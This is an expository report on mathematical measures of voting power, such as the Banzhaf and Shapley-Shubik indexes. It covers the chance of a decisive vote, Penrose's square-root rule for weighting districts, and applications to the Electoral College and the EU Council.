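In 1946, Penrose was considering how much voting power each country should have in a world assembly. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and noted without proof that this equals half the chance of being decisive. In a 1952 book, he redefined power as twice this amount, which made it identical to the Banzhaf measure.

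Penrose also calculated the power of a "resolute" bloc whose members always vote together while everyone else votes at random. By the normal approximation, a bloc of 1,000 facing a million random voters is decisive about 68% of the time and wins about 84%. A bloc has this much power only because the other voters' independent choices nearly cancel out. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that Penrose's work fell into neglect partly because the Cold War ended hopes that the United Nations would become a world government.

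After the US Supreme Court applied "one person, one vote" to legislative districts in 1962 and 1964, Banzhaf doubted that legislatures could satisfy the principle by giving members different numbers of votes. In 1965 he proposed comparing two legislators by the number of voting combinations in which each could change the outcome, and said that he was making no assumption about how likely the combinations were. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no reason to count all combinations equally. By 1968, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf was describing all combinations as equally likely "a priori" and measuring a voter's power as the fraction of them in which that voter could change the outcome, which is Penrose's measure.

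New York's highest court adopted part of the argument, ruling that county boards had to support their weighted voting plans with computer analyses of each member's mathematical voting power. The Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting in favour of districts of equal size, and American interest in the voting power measure declined.

The sociologist James Coleman reached the measure by asking how easily a group can act. In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, Leech (2002) explains that Coleman rejected the Shapley-Shubik index because its authors had derived it from games in which the winners divide a prize. A law has consequences that its supporters cannot divide among themselves in this way. Coleman instead defined three quantities:

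- The power of the group to act is the share of all possible divisions in which a proposal passes.
- A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing divisions in which the proposal would fail without that member's support.
- A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing divisions in which that member's support would make the proposal pass.

Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, half of all divisions pass, and both of the individual measures equal the Banzhaf measure. They differ when, for example, five members must agree unanimously, so that only one of the 32 possible divisions passes. Each member's power to prevent action is then 1, the power to initiate action is 1/31, and the Banzhaf measure is 1/16. The Banzhaf measure alone does not show that each member can block any proposal but can hardly ever bring one about. The two powers are reversed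 for a fire alarm that any of the five can set off. Each member's power to initiate action is 1 and the power to prevent it is 1/31, while the Banzhaf measure is again 1/16.

Coleman applied these ideas to the United Nations in a 1968 paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, and concluded that the Security Council's original rules had nearly immobilised it and that its later enlargement made action still harder. He appears not to have known of Banzhaf's work when he published his measures in 1971. Rae, whose 1969 study of majority rule used the probability of success, apparently did not know of it either. Felsenthal and Machover report that in 1979 Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley, unaware that Penrose had stated the connection in 1946, pointed out that Rae's index was "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise".

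### What "a priori" means

The Banzhaf measure is *a priori* because it depends only on the rules of the vote, not on the voters' opinions, their alliances or the content of the proposals. Two countries with equal weights in a council, for example, have equal a priori power even if one has more allies and gets its way more often. Leech describes the coin flip as representing each member's right to vote either way, rather than as a prediction of how members will behave. Penrose, however, also defended the assumption as a rough description of behaviour. He argued that voters cannot easily predict what an elected representative will do, so their votes are more random in effect than they seem to the voters.

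Even if we disregard everything about the voters, we still have to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, consider 20 voters about whom we know nothing. The principle of insufficient reason assigns equal probability to possibilities that we have no grounds to distinguish, and they apply it to the 1,048,576 ways in which these voters could divide. Of these, 184,756 are even splits, so an even split has a probability of 17.6%. If we instead treated every number of yes votes from 0 to 20 as equally likely, as IAC and the Shapley-Shubik index do, the probability would be 1/21, or 4.8%. Felsenthal and Machover reject this alternative because a unanimous yes can occur in only one way. There is a separate dispute about whether a measure that disregards actual opinions is useful for designing institutions, which this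 report discusses with the evidence from real elections.

Banzhaf separated the power that a rule gives a voter from the effects of how other citizens vote. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state may have almost no chance of changing the result there. But the voting rules don't cause this, so Banzhaf's measure assigns that voter the same power as someone in an evenly divided state with the same population and number of electoral votes.

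## Voting power when one alternative is favoured

Under the Banzhaf measure, which assumes that each voter independently supports either alternative with probability 0.5, a voter among a million has about a 0.08% chance of casting the decisive vote. If each of the others instead supports alternative A with probability 0.51, the chance drops to about 10⁻⁹⁰. If nobody knows exactly how the electorate leans, the chance is typically within a factor of ten or so of one in a million.

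### A known lean

Suppose that n other voters, where n is even, vote independently and each supports A with probability p. They split evenly with probability C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2). This is the coin-flip probability, C(n, n/2)/2^n, multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2), so for large n it is about

√(2/(πn)) × (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

When p is one half, 4p(1 − p) equals 1 and the second factor has no effect. When p is 0.51, 4p(1 − p) equals 0.9996. With 10,000 other voters, the exponent is 5,000 and the second factor is 0.135. With a million other voters, the exponent is 500,000 and the factor is about 10⁻⁸⁷.

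| Probability of supporting A | 100 others | 10,000 others | 1,000,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.080% |
| 0.501 | 8.0% | 0.78% | 0.011% |
| 0.51 | 7.8% | 0.11% | about 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| 0.55 | 4.8% | about 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |

Nathaniel Beck in 1975 and Howard Margolis in 1977 published approximations to this probability, and Beck's tables showed how quickly it falls as p moves away from one half. Owen and Grofman (1984), in *To vote or not to vote*, gave a simple form for the decline in which the second factor is close to e^(−2nq²), where q is the lean, so that p = 1/2 + q. The chance of a decisive vote therefore falls exponentially with both the square of the lean and the number of voters, whereas under coin flips it falls only as one over the square root of the number of voters.

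The coin-flip figure is a good approximation only if the lean is small compared with 1/√n. A lean of a quarter of 1/√n reduces the chance by 12%, and a lean of 1/√n by 86%. For a million voters, 1/√n is a tenth of a percentage point, far too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

Leans in opposite directions have the reverse effect. Suppose half of the other voters support A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The expected result is still a tie, but the number of votes for A varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.3√n instead of 0.5√n, so an even split is about two thirds more likely than if every voter flipped a coin. If half are certain to support A and half are certain to oppose it, the remaining voter always decides.

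Owen and Grofman used the formula to estimate how many people would find voting worthwhile. If electing the preferred candidate is worth 1,000 times the cost of voting, a citizen should vote only if the chance of being decisive is at least one in a thousand. Voting remains worthwhile until about 640,000 people take part if p is 0.5, about 10,000 if p is 0.51, and about 200 if p is 0.6. Owen and Grofman concluded that people must have other reasons for voting.

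### Winning without power

When voters choose by independent coin flips, a voter with power P is on the winning side with probability 1/2 + P/2. This formula fails when voters lean towards one alternative, A. Haggstrom, Kalai and Mossel (2004) recall in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* that, by Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently chooses A with probability p above one half, A's chance of winning tends to one as the electorate grows. With p = 0.7 and a million voters, A practically always wins, so a voter who shares the lean is on the winning side 70% of the time. That voter's power is practically zero, so the coin-flip formula would give about 50%.

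When A is strongly favoured, a voter certain to support A would almost always get their way and one certain to support B almost never would, even though both have the same negligible power. Rules that give citizens equal influence therefore do not necessarily give them equal chances of getting their way, although they would if everyone voted by flipping a fair coin.

Luxembourg, for example, had no voting power in the Council of Ministers before 1973, because its vote could never change the result. It would still have been on the winning side half the time if all six governments had voted by coin flip, and 65% of the time if each had supported proposals with probability 0.8.

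In a study of voting bodies whose members' votes are correlated, Klößner finds that a powerless voter does best when the others decide by simple majority.

### A lean towards yes and a high threshold

Under simple majority rule, any shared lean moves the expected result away from the point where one vote decides the outcome. If a proposal needs a larger majority, a lean towards yes can bring the expected result closer to that point. Suppose a body of 100 voters requires 67 votes in favour. A member is decisive if exactly 66 of the other 99 vote yes. If those 99 vote independently, the probability of this is about 0.03% when each votes yes with probability 1/2, and about 8.5% when each does so with probability 2/3.

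In the Council of 1958, France was decisive if the other five governments together cast 8 to 11 of the 12 yes votes a proposal needed. The chance of this was 31% if each of them voted by coin flip, but 44% if each voted yes with probability 0.8. The Banzhaf measure, which assumes coin flips, can therefore understate as well as overstate the chance of a decisive vote.

If voters decide by coin flip, a high threshold also blocks nearly every proposal. After the European Union's enlargement in 2007, 27 governments held 345 votes in the Council under the Treaty of Nice, and a proposal needed 255. If each government tosses a fair coin, the yes votes average 172.5 with a standard deviation of about 40. The threshold is about two standard deviations above the average, so only about 2% of proposals pass. The treaty's other requirements, a majority of governments and 62% of the population, make almost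 no difference.

The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the weights with a requirement that 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population, vote in favour. If each of the same 27 governments votes by coin flip, the share of the population whose governments vote yes has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. About one proposal in six then meets the 65% requirement, and about 13% of proposals meet both requirements.

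The Council approves nearly every measure that it puts to a formal vote, most of them with no votes against. This record doesn't show how governments would vote on a proposal chosen at random, because ministers and their officials negotiate first and the chair seldom calls a vote that is likely to fail. But the approval rate is so far above both 2% and 13% that neither figure can serve as a forecast. Both figures measure what Coleman called the power of a group to act, which is a property of the voting rules.

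The comparison between the Nice and Lisbon voting rules also depends on the assumption that each government is equally likely to vote yes or no. Under that assumption, a proposal is about six times as likely to pass under Lisbon as under Nice. If each government instead votes yes independently with probability 0.8, about three quarters of proposals pass under Nice and nearly nine tenths under Lisbon, so the ratio falls to about 1.2.

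### When nobody knows the lean

Voting power falls to 10⁻⁹⁰ only if every voter's probability of supporting A is exactly 0.51, which makes the outcome almost certain in a large electorate. Before a real election, the level of support is itself uncertain, because a common swing may move many voters at once.

Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, argues that most calculations of the previous twenty years were wrong because they assumed that voters know in advance how many people will vote for each candidate. Fischer traces this method to Banzhaf and Beck. Strictly speaking, it assumes only that voters know p, but in a large electorate this is nearly the same thing. In 1975, I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer published what Fischer considers the correct method. According to Myatt (2012), in *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout*, their paper was largely forgotten, and Gary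 Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild rediscovered the result in 1981.

Suppose all voters share the same p, but p is itself random, with probability density f. Given p, they vote independently. To find the chance of an even split among n other voters, we average the earlier expression over all values of p:

∫ C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2) × f(p) dp.

Apart from f(p), the integrand is a narrow hump centred on one half, with a width of order 1/√n. In a large electorate f hardly changes across the hump, so we can replace it by its value at one half. The area under the hump is exactly 1/(n + 1), which leaves

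f(1/2)/(n + 1), or about f(1/2)/n.

In a large electorate A's share of the vote is close to p, so f is also approximately the density of the vote share. Uncertainty about the vote share stays the same as the electorate grows, but the number of possible counts increases in proportion to n, so the probability of each count falls in proportion to 1/n. Under coin flips the vote share concentrates near one half as n grows, which partly offsets this decline, so the probability of a tie falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

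Myatt notes that the formula has to be halved for someone choosing between voting and staying at home. If the other votes are tied, a coin toss would settle the election, so a vote for the preferred side raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If that side is one vote behind, the extra vote creates a tie and raises its chance from zero to 50%. The full formula applies to switching a vote from one side to the other.

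#### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecast gives A 52% of the vote with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the error is normally distributed. The density at one half is

f(1/2) = 1/(0.03 × √(2π)) × e^(−(0.02/0.03)²/2) ≈ 13.3 × 0.80 ≈ 10.6.

The chance of a decisive vote is therefore about 10.6/n. The table compares it with two calculations that treat p as known.

| Assumption about p | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
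|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Forecast of 0.52 ± 0.03 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Exactly 0.52 | 1 in 380,000 | about 10⁻³⁵¹ |

Gelman and colleagues use the same forecast as an example in their 2004 paper, but the constant they print is much too small. The exponent in their formula contains 0.05 instead of 0.02, the distance from 52% to 50%. Even with that error, the formula would give 3.3/n rather than the figure they print.

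#### A lower bound

A forecast of this kind requires the whole distribution of the vote share. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a bound by the philosopher Toby Ord that requires only the underdog's probability of winning, u, and the assumption that the distribution has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark doesn't contain the peak, so on that side the probability of each vote count never falls towards the centre. The roughly n/2 counts on that side have a total probability of at least u. The count at the centre is at least as likely as their average, so a vote is decisive with probability at least 2u/n.

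If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning among a million voters, the probability that one vote is decisive is at least one in five million. In the forecast above, where the underdog wins about 25% of the time, the bound is 0.5/n, about a twentieth of the calculated value. The bound is loose, but it rules out astronomically small probabilities for any election whose result is in real doubt. It is also consistent with the figure of 10⁻⁹⁰, because with p fixed at 0.51 and a million voters, the underdog's chance of winning is only about 10⁻⁸⁹.

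#### Turnout by the underdog's supporters

An alternative's lead in popularity can differ from its lead in votes. If A is twice as popular as B but B's supporters are twice as likely to vote, the two sides cast about the same number of votes. In Myatt's model, where voting is voluntary and costly and nobody knows the candidates' exact popularity, the underdog's supporters turn out at a higher rate, which offsets the leader's expected advantage. In Myatt's example, a region has 100,000 people, three quarters of them eligible to vote, and the leader's popularity probably lies between 57% and 62%. If voters are willing to turn out for a 1-in-2,500 chance of changing the result, more than half of them vote.

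### The Shapley-Shubik index

When p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, f equals 1 everywhere and the chance of a decisive vote is exactly one divided by the total number of voters. This is the IAC model with two alternatives, in which every number of yes votes is equally likely.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik derived the same number differently in 1954. They imagined members joining a coalition in support of a proposal one at a time, with all orders equally likely. A member's *Shapley-Shubik index* is the probability that their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Exactly one member does so in each order, so the indexes always add up to 1. Napel describes one rationale for the ordering, in which the most enthusiastic members join first and the last member whose support is necessary can demand concessions.

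The two routes agree for any voting rule. Suppose that in a body of N members, a given member is decisive when a particular group of s others votes yes and the remaining N − s − 1 vote no. The members of the group can arrive first in s! orders and the remaining members afterwards in (N − s − 1)! orders, so this case has probability

s! × (N − s − 1)!/N!.

When all N voters have the same probability p of voting yes, a given division of the voters other than the one whose power is being measured, with s voting yes and N − s − 1 voting no, has probability p^s × (1 − p)^(N − s − 1). The average of this over all p from 0 to 1 is s!(N − s − 1)!/N!, which is the weight the Shapley-Shubik index gives that division. The Banzhaf measure gives every division the same weight, 1/2^(N − 1), while the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to lopsided divisions, because a shared p near 0 or 1 makes near-unanimous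 votes common.

In a committee of five that requires unanimity, for example, a member is decisive only when the other four all vote yes. The Banzhaf measure is 1/16, whereas the Shapley-Shubik index is 1/5. The difference can be much larger, and in the opposite direction, when a bloc faces many individual voters. Penrose's bloc of 1,000 votes, facing a million individual voters, is decisive when their margin is below 1,000. This happens about 68% of the time if each of them votes by coin flip, but only about 0.1% of the time if they all have the same probability p of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the second case, the bloc's power is roughly equal to its share of the total votes, which is also about 0.1%.

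The two measures nevertheless always rank the members of a weighted voting body in the same order, as Napel notes. They differ in how much more power they assign to one member than another.

#### Two averages of one formula

The mathematician Guillermo Owen showed how to obtain both measures from a single polynomial, which he called the multilinear extension of the voting rule. If each member i votes yes independently with probability pᵢ, the polynomial gives the probability that the proposal passes. For three voters under simple majority it is

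p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The chance of passing increases with p₁ at a rate equal to the difference between the chance if the first voter says yes and the chance if that voter says no. This difference is the first voter's probability of being decisive, p₂ + p₃ − 2p₂p₃. It equals 1/2, the Banzhaf measure, when p₂ and p₃ are both 1/2. If p₂ and p₃ both equal p, it is 2p(1 − p), and averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives 1/3, the Shapley-Shubik index.

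Philip Straffin expressed the difference as a choice between two assumptions. Under *homogeneity*, all voters share one unknown probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives the Shapley-Shubik index. Under *independence*, each voter has a separate unknown pᵢ, drawn uniformly and independently, which gives the Banzhaf measure. Individual leanings make no difference under independence because a vote cast with an unknown probability that averages one half is equivalent to a fair coin flip. Voters may therefore all hold strong opinions under the Banzhaf measure, provided that an observer cannot predict which way anyone leans and that knowing one person's opinion doesn't help predict another's.

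### Between a shared lean and independent coins

We can move gradually between the two measures by letting p vary around one half and reducing the variation. A convenient family for this is the Beta(a, a) distribution, whose density is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(a − 1). It is uniform when a = 1 and concentrates around one half as a increases. If a is a whole number, it corresponds to an urn that starts with a balls marked "yes" and a balls marked "no", where each drawn ball is returned along with one more of the same kind.

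The table shows the chance of a decisive vote.

| a | Standard deviation of p | 100 others | 10,000 others | 1,000,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IAC) | 28.9 points | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 10.9 points | 3.2% | 0.035% | 0.00035% |
| 100 | 3.5 points | 6.5% | 0.11% | 0.0011% |
| 10,000 | 0.35 points | 7.9% | 0.65% | 0.011% |
| No variation (IC) | 0 | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.080% |

In the first row, each hundredfold increase in the electorate divides the chance by about 100, and in the last row it divides it by 10. The row for a = 10,000 starts like the last one and ends more like the first. Unless a is very small, the values are close to

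√(2/(πn)) × √(2a/(n + 2a)).

When 2a is much larger than n, the second factor is nearly 1 and the coin-flip result holds. When n is much larger than 2a, the expression is proportional to 1/n. The change occurs around n = 2a, where the random variation of independent votes is as large as the uncertainty about p. For a million voters, this corresponds to a standard deviation in p of about 0.05 percentage points. The coin-flip figure therefore holds only if the lean is no more than about 1/√n and is nearly certain to be that small.

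If voters choose independently with a known p, the predicted power in a large electorate changes abruptly as p moves away from one half. In the shared-p model, where p is uncertain, a small change in the forecast changes the predicted power only slightly, which Chamberlain and Rothschild considered an advantage.

#### How large the groups are

In real electorates, opinion may move together within a family, region or occupation rather than across the whole population. Straffin suggested such a model for votes on amending the Canadian constitution, in which the four Atlantic provinces might share a common p while Quebec and British Columbia act independently. In *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016) derive general results for this model, with each group's p drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and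 1.

If the groups stay small while the number of voters N grows, a vote is still decisive with probability of order 1/√N. In an electorate made up entirely of couples, the correlation between partners' votes is 1/3. This raises the variance of the margin by a third compared with independent votes, so the chance of an even split falls from 0.798/√N to 0.691/√N. Groups of four double the variance and lower the chance to 0.564/√N.

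If the number of groups is fixed and their size grows with the population, the chance of a decisive vote is of order 1/N. With two equally large groups, A's share of the total vote is close to the average of two independent uniform variables. This average has density 2 at one half, so the chance is about 2/N. Ten equal groups raise it only to about 4.3/N. Agreement within households therefore leaves the chance of order 1/√N, but a single common influence on each of ten regions reduces it to order 1/N. Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, also found from election returns that very close elections are rarer than a model of independent coin flips predicts.

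### How large the error of the Banzhaf measure is

A known lean and a dependence between votes can also occur together. Kaniovski (2010), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications*, gives a formula for the case in which every voter supports A with probability p and every pair of votes has the same correlation c, with no further dependence among three or more votes. For three voters under simple majority, a vote is decisive with the following probabilities:

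| p | c | Chance of a decisive vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 30% |

The Banzhaf measure is 50% in every row. When p = 0.5, Kaniovski's formula multiplies the coin-flip probability of being decisive by 1 − nc/2, where n is the number of other voters and c is the correlation between votes. With eight other voters and a correlation of 0.1, a vote is decisive 16.4% of the time instead of 27.3%. The Banzhaf measure is therefore too high when the correlation is positive and too low when it is negative. The formula applies only to small correlations. With nine voters, p = 0.5 and no higher-order dependence, c cannot exceed 0.25, and at that value the other eight never split evenly.

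Kaniovski concludes that the error from unequal probabilities is more severe than that from correlation. For a large electorate, this follows from the earlier results, since a known lean reduces the chance of a decisive vote exponentially, while shared uncertainty about p reduces it at worst from order 1/√n to order 1/n.

The two errors do not simply add up, because Kaniovski's formula implies that a positive correlation makes a decisive vote more likely when the lean is larger than about half of 1/√n. With eight other voters and p = 0.75, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance from 8.7% to 12.1%. The expected split is 6 to 2, and correlation spreads the possible counts more widely, so a 4 to 4 tie occurs more often. An uncertain p also spreads the counts, which raises the chance above the figure of 10⁻⁹⁰.

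Kaniovski shows that if we know p but nothing about the dependence between votes, the chance of a decisive vote can be anything from zero to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. When p is above one half, the upper limit is 2(1 − p), because an even split requires half the others to oppose A, and on average only a share 1 − p of them do. With p = 0.51 this limit is 98%, even among a million voters. To reach it, the others would have to split exactly evenly 98% of the time and all support A in the remaining 2%. No real electorate behaves like this, but the example shows that voting power collapses under a known lean because the votes are also assumed to be independent.

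Most applied work uses the Banzhaf measure or the Shapley-Shubik index. Kaniovski and Das (2015) compared the two when votes are correlated, simulating all possible voting rules with up to six voters. Both measures tended to overestimate power when the correlation was positive, but in most scenarios the Shapley-Shubik index was closer to the actual probability of a decisive vote.

Whether that probability should still be called power is a separate question. Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, discusses Moshé Machover's objection that votes may be correlated so that the divisions in which a certain voter would be decisive never occur. If three members always vote alike, for instance, none of them is ever decisive under simple majority, yet it seems odd to say that none has any influence. Beisbart responds by extending the usual notion of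 voting power to a series of powers of different ranks, which together describe an individual's influence more precisely.

Kaniovski accepts the Banzhaf measure for judging voting rules when a constitution is being written, but calls it a poor measure of the actual probability of being decisive afterwards.

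## Fair weights and reversed outcomes when votes are counted by district

In many decisions, citizens vote in districts, and each district then casts a block of votes in a council, as American states do in the Electoral College. If every citizen votes by flipping a fair coin, all citizens have equal power when each district's voting power in the council is proportional to the square root of its population. If a common swing moves each district as a whole, fair weights are close to proportional to population. Real election results fit the common-swing case much better. When votes are counted by district, the side with fewer votes can also win. With coin-flip votes and many equal districts, this happens in about 20.6% of elections.

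### The square-root rule

A citizen changes the council's decision only if their vote decides the district and the district's block of votes decides the council. Under impartial culture these two events are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities derived earlier: about √(2/(πn)) in a district with n voters, and about √(2/π) × w/W for a district with weight w in a large council that no member dominates, where W is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. The citizen's power is therefore

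(2/π) × w/(W√n).

W is the same for everyone, so citizens have equal power if w is proportional to √n. Suppose one district has four million voters and another has one million. A citizen of the larger district has half the chance of deciding the district's vote, so the larger district needs twice the weight. This is the *square-root rule*, which Penrose proposed in 1946. He concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million.

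The size of the majorities leads to the same rule. A representative who votes yes for a divided district represents, on balance, only the surplus of supporters over opponents. If voters decide by coin flip, this surplus averages √(2n/π), which is about 800 people in a district of one million and 1,600 in a district of four million. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give an example in which weights follow population instead. Italy splits 30 million to 29 million in favour of a proposal, a majority in Malta also supports it, and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. Italy and Malta outvote Spain, although about 72 million people oppose the proposal and fewer than 31 million support it.

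Even with fair weights, districts reduce voters' power, since simple majority rule gives the highest average power when votes are coin flips. With equal districts and N voters in total, the formula gives each citizen a power of 0.64/√N, compared with 0.80/√N in a direct vote. Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How much does a vote count*, illustrate the loss with nine voters, some of whom form blocs. Members of a bloc first vote among themselves and then all support the bloc's majority choice.

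| Arrangement | Power inside a bloc | Power outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| One bloc of three | 39.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| One bloc of five | 37.5% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Three blocs of three | 25.0% | – | 25.0% |

If three of nine voters form a bloc, they gain power at the expense of the other six. If the others respond by forming blocs of their own, everyone ends up with less power than at the start. Adding more layers of blocs makes the loss larger. If 6,561 voters form groups of three, which form larger groups of three, and so on, each voter is decisive with probability 1/256, compared with about 1/102 in a direct vote.

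### Banzhaf's claim about large states

Nearly every American state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, and the number of those votes grows roughly in proportion to population. If everyone votes by coin flip, a citizen's power is proportional to w/√n, so it grows with the square root of the state's population. In 1968 Banzhaf calculated from the 1960 census that a voter in New York had 3.312 times the voting power of a voter in the least favoured part of the country. This contradicted the common view that the Electoral College helps small states, which each have at least three electoral votes regardless of population. The National Grange, which mainly represented rural interests in the less populous states, supported the system because it believed that its members benefited, but by Banzhaf's calculation they were at a disadvantage.

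The 1990 figures from Miller show how the advantage arises. California's bloc had about 20 times the power of Alaska's. California had 54 times as many people, so each Californian had about 1/7.4 of an Alaskan's chance of deciding their own state's result. Multiplying the two ratios gives a Californian 2.8 times the power of an Alaskan.

The claim met with objections almost at once. Sickels (1968), in *The Power Index and the Electoral College*, contrasted it with the conventional view that every vote within a state has equal power, as does every electoral vote. On that view, a person's voting power depends on the number of electoral votes per person, which favours small states. Both sides accepted that large states have more electoral votes, but they disagreed about how quickly one person's chance of deciding a state falls as the state grows.

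### Square-root weights for the European Union

Penrose warned in 1952 that requiring two majorities, one of countries and one of population, would favour large countries. The European Union later adopted such a rule in the Treaty of Lisbon. According to Życzkowski and Słomczyński, the population requirement favours the largest members and the country requirement favours the smallest, so medium-sized members lose influence. The earlier Treaty of Nice, by contrast, gave Germany much less power than the square-root rule would.

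*Penrose voting system and optimal quota* credits Laruelle and Widgrén with proposing the rule for the Union independently of Penrose. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) suggested the best-known version in *Voting in the European Union*. It gives each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population and requires 62% of the total weight to pass a proposal. The press named it the Jagiellonian Compromise, after their university in Kraków. It would give the largest countries more power than the Nice rules did and less than the Lisbon rules do.

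The threshold matters because the square-root rule concerns voting power, which is not always proportional to weight. If each country votes by coin flip, the total weight of those voting yes is approximately normally distributed around one half. A country is decisive if the others' total falls short of the threshold by no more than that country's weight. If the normal curve were a straight line across that range, the country's power would be proportional to its weight. The curve is closest to a straight line one standard deviation from its centre, where it changes from bending down to bending up, so the best threshold is one standard deviation above one half.

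For a union of M countries with randomly chosen populations, this threshold is about 1/2 + 1/√(πM), a formula derived by Życzkowski and Słomczyński. It gives 60.9% for 27 countries, close to the 61.5% they calculate from the actual populations of the 27 members at the time. Because the threshold is one standard deviation above the centre, about 16% of proposals would pass if governments voted by coin flip, slightly more than under Lisbon. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, found that even with the best thresholds, the Nice and Lisbon rules remained far from the square-root distribution.

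### What a common swing does to the rule

Suppose each district has its own common swing in opinion, which makes its vote share uncertain by several percentage points whatever its population. As in a single electorate, a citizen then decides the district's vote with probability f(1/2)/n, where f is the probability density of the vote share. If the swings are independent across districts and equally likely to go either way, each district still votes yes or no with equal probability, so its power in the council remains roughly proportional to its weight w. A citizen's overall power is now roughly proportional to w/n, so weights proportional to population are fair.

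The argument from majorities changes in the same way. With a common swing, the expected majority is a fixed share of the district's population, such as 10%, so a district with four times as many people has an expected majority four times as large.

Applying this to Miller's figures reverses Banzhaf's conclusion. California's bloc is still about 20 times as powerful as Alaska's, but a Californian now has only 1/54 of an Alaskan's chance of deciding the state, so the Alaskan has 2.7 times the Californian's power. The two calculations use the same rules and populations and differ only in their assumption about how votes vary together.

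In practice an election this close leads to recounts and lawsuits, as in Florida in 2000, but Gelman and colleagues show that such disputes hardly affect the calculated chance that a single vote is decisive. Suppose that a candidate's chance of being declared the winner rises gradually from zero to one over a range of a few thousand votes. Each additional vote in that range adds a little to that chance, and the additions sum to one. A vote then matters slightly at many possible counts instead of deciding the election at only one, and the total is still f(1/2)/n.

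### The size of majorities in real elections

The choice between the two rules depends on whether large districts have closer elections. If voters flip coins, the typical distance of the vote share from 50% shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. If swings are equally large everywhere, the distance does not shrink as n grows. Gelman and colleagues fitted a power of n to this distance, using the results of every presidential election from 1960 to 2000 in every state, excluding the District of Columbia, and found a best-fitting exponent of −0.16.

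California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. California's typical majority, as a percentage, should therefore be about a sixth of Vermont's if the exponent is −0.5, and more than half of Vermont's if it is −0.16.

Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis for five other kinds of election: the lower and upper houses of American state legislatures from 1984 to 1990, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate from 1988 to 1996, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They left out contests in which the losing party received less than 10%. All the exponents were closer to zero than to −0.5, and they summarise the results as roughly n^(−0.1). That makes the chance of a decisive vote proportional to n^(−0.9), and fair weights proportional to n^0.9.

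| Rule | Weight of a district with 100 times the population |
|---|---|
| Square root | 10 |
| Power of 0.84 (from the presidential data) | 48 |
| Power of 0.9 | 63 |
| Proportional | 100 |

Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power because proportional weights are simpler to explain and nearly the same. They would also base weights on population rather than turnout. They accept that this gives each voter in a low-turnout district more power, because those voters also represent children, non-citizens and others who did not vote.

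To find out why the square-root pattern fails, they removed the swings from the presidential data by shifting each year's results in the 435 congressional districts so that the two parties had equal shares nationally. They then grouped the districts at random into artificial states of the usual sizes. The majorities in these states shrank with an exponent of −0.494, almost exactly as coin flips would give. Random grouping is bound to produce an exponent close to −0.5, so this result illustrates the mechanism rather than adding evidence. Each district still had its own political lean, and its residents were nothing like independent coin flippers. The square-root pattern requires only that a larger state contain proportionally more independent pieces. Real states don't meet this condition because neighbouring districts share leans and swings.

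A state's typical margin is also an imperfect guide to its chance of a tie. Utah's elections are lopsided in a predictable direction, and if the national contest is close enough for Utah's electoral votes to matter, the vote in Utah will almost certainly not be close. A second analysis allows for this by estimating how likely a vote in each state was to decide the presidency. It uses forecasts of each state's vote, based on information available two months before each election between 1952 and 1992. The probabilities hardly depended on a state's size, although voters in the very smallest states did slightly better because of the minimum of three electoral votes. Gelman and Katz therefore conclude that small states have had the advantage, contrary to Banzhaf.

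The loss of average power from voting by state also largely disappears in realistic simulations. In a chapter of *Rethinking the Vote* (2004), Gelman, Katz and Gary King started from the actual results since 1960 and added random shifts at the national, regional, state and district levels. The average chance of a decisive vote was about the same under a popular vote, the Electoral College and a system with one electoral vote per congressional district. It varied far more between election years than between systems. They assumed that campaigns and turnout would stay the same under each system, which they admit is doubtful.

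#### Replies

Defenders of the square-root rule do not dispute that votes are correlated. Życzkowski and Słomczyński argue that the correlations vary from case to case and over time, which makes it hard to base a better rule on them. They also cite Werner Kirsch's argument that correlations between voters tend to weaken over time, and conclude that a rule meant for the future may reasonably assume none.

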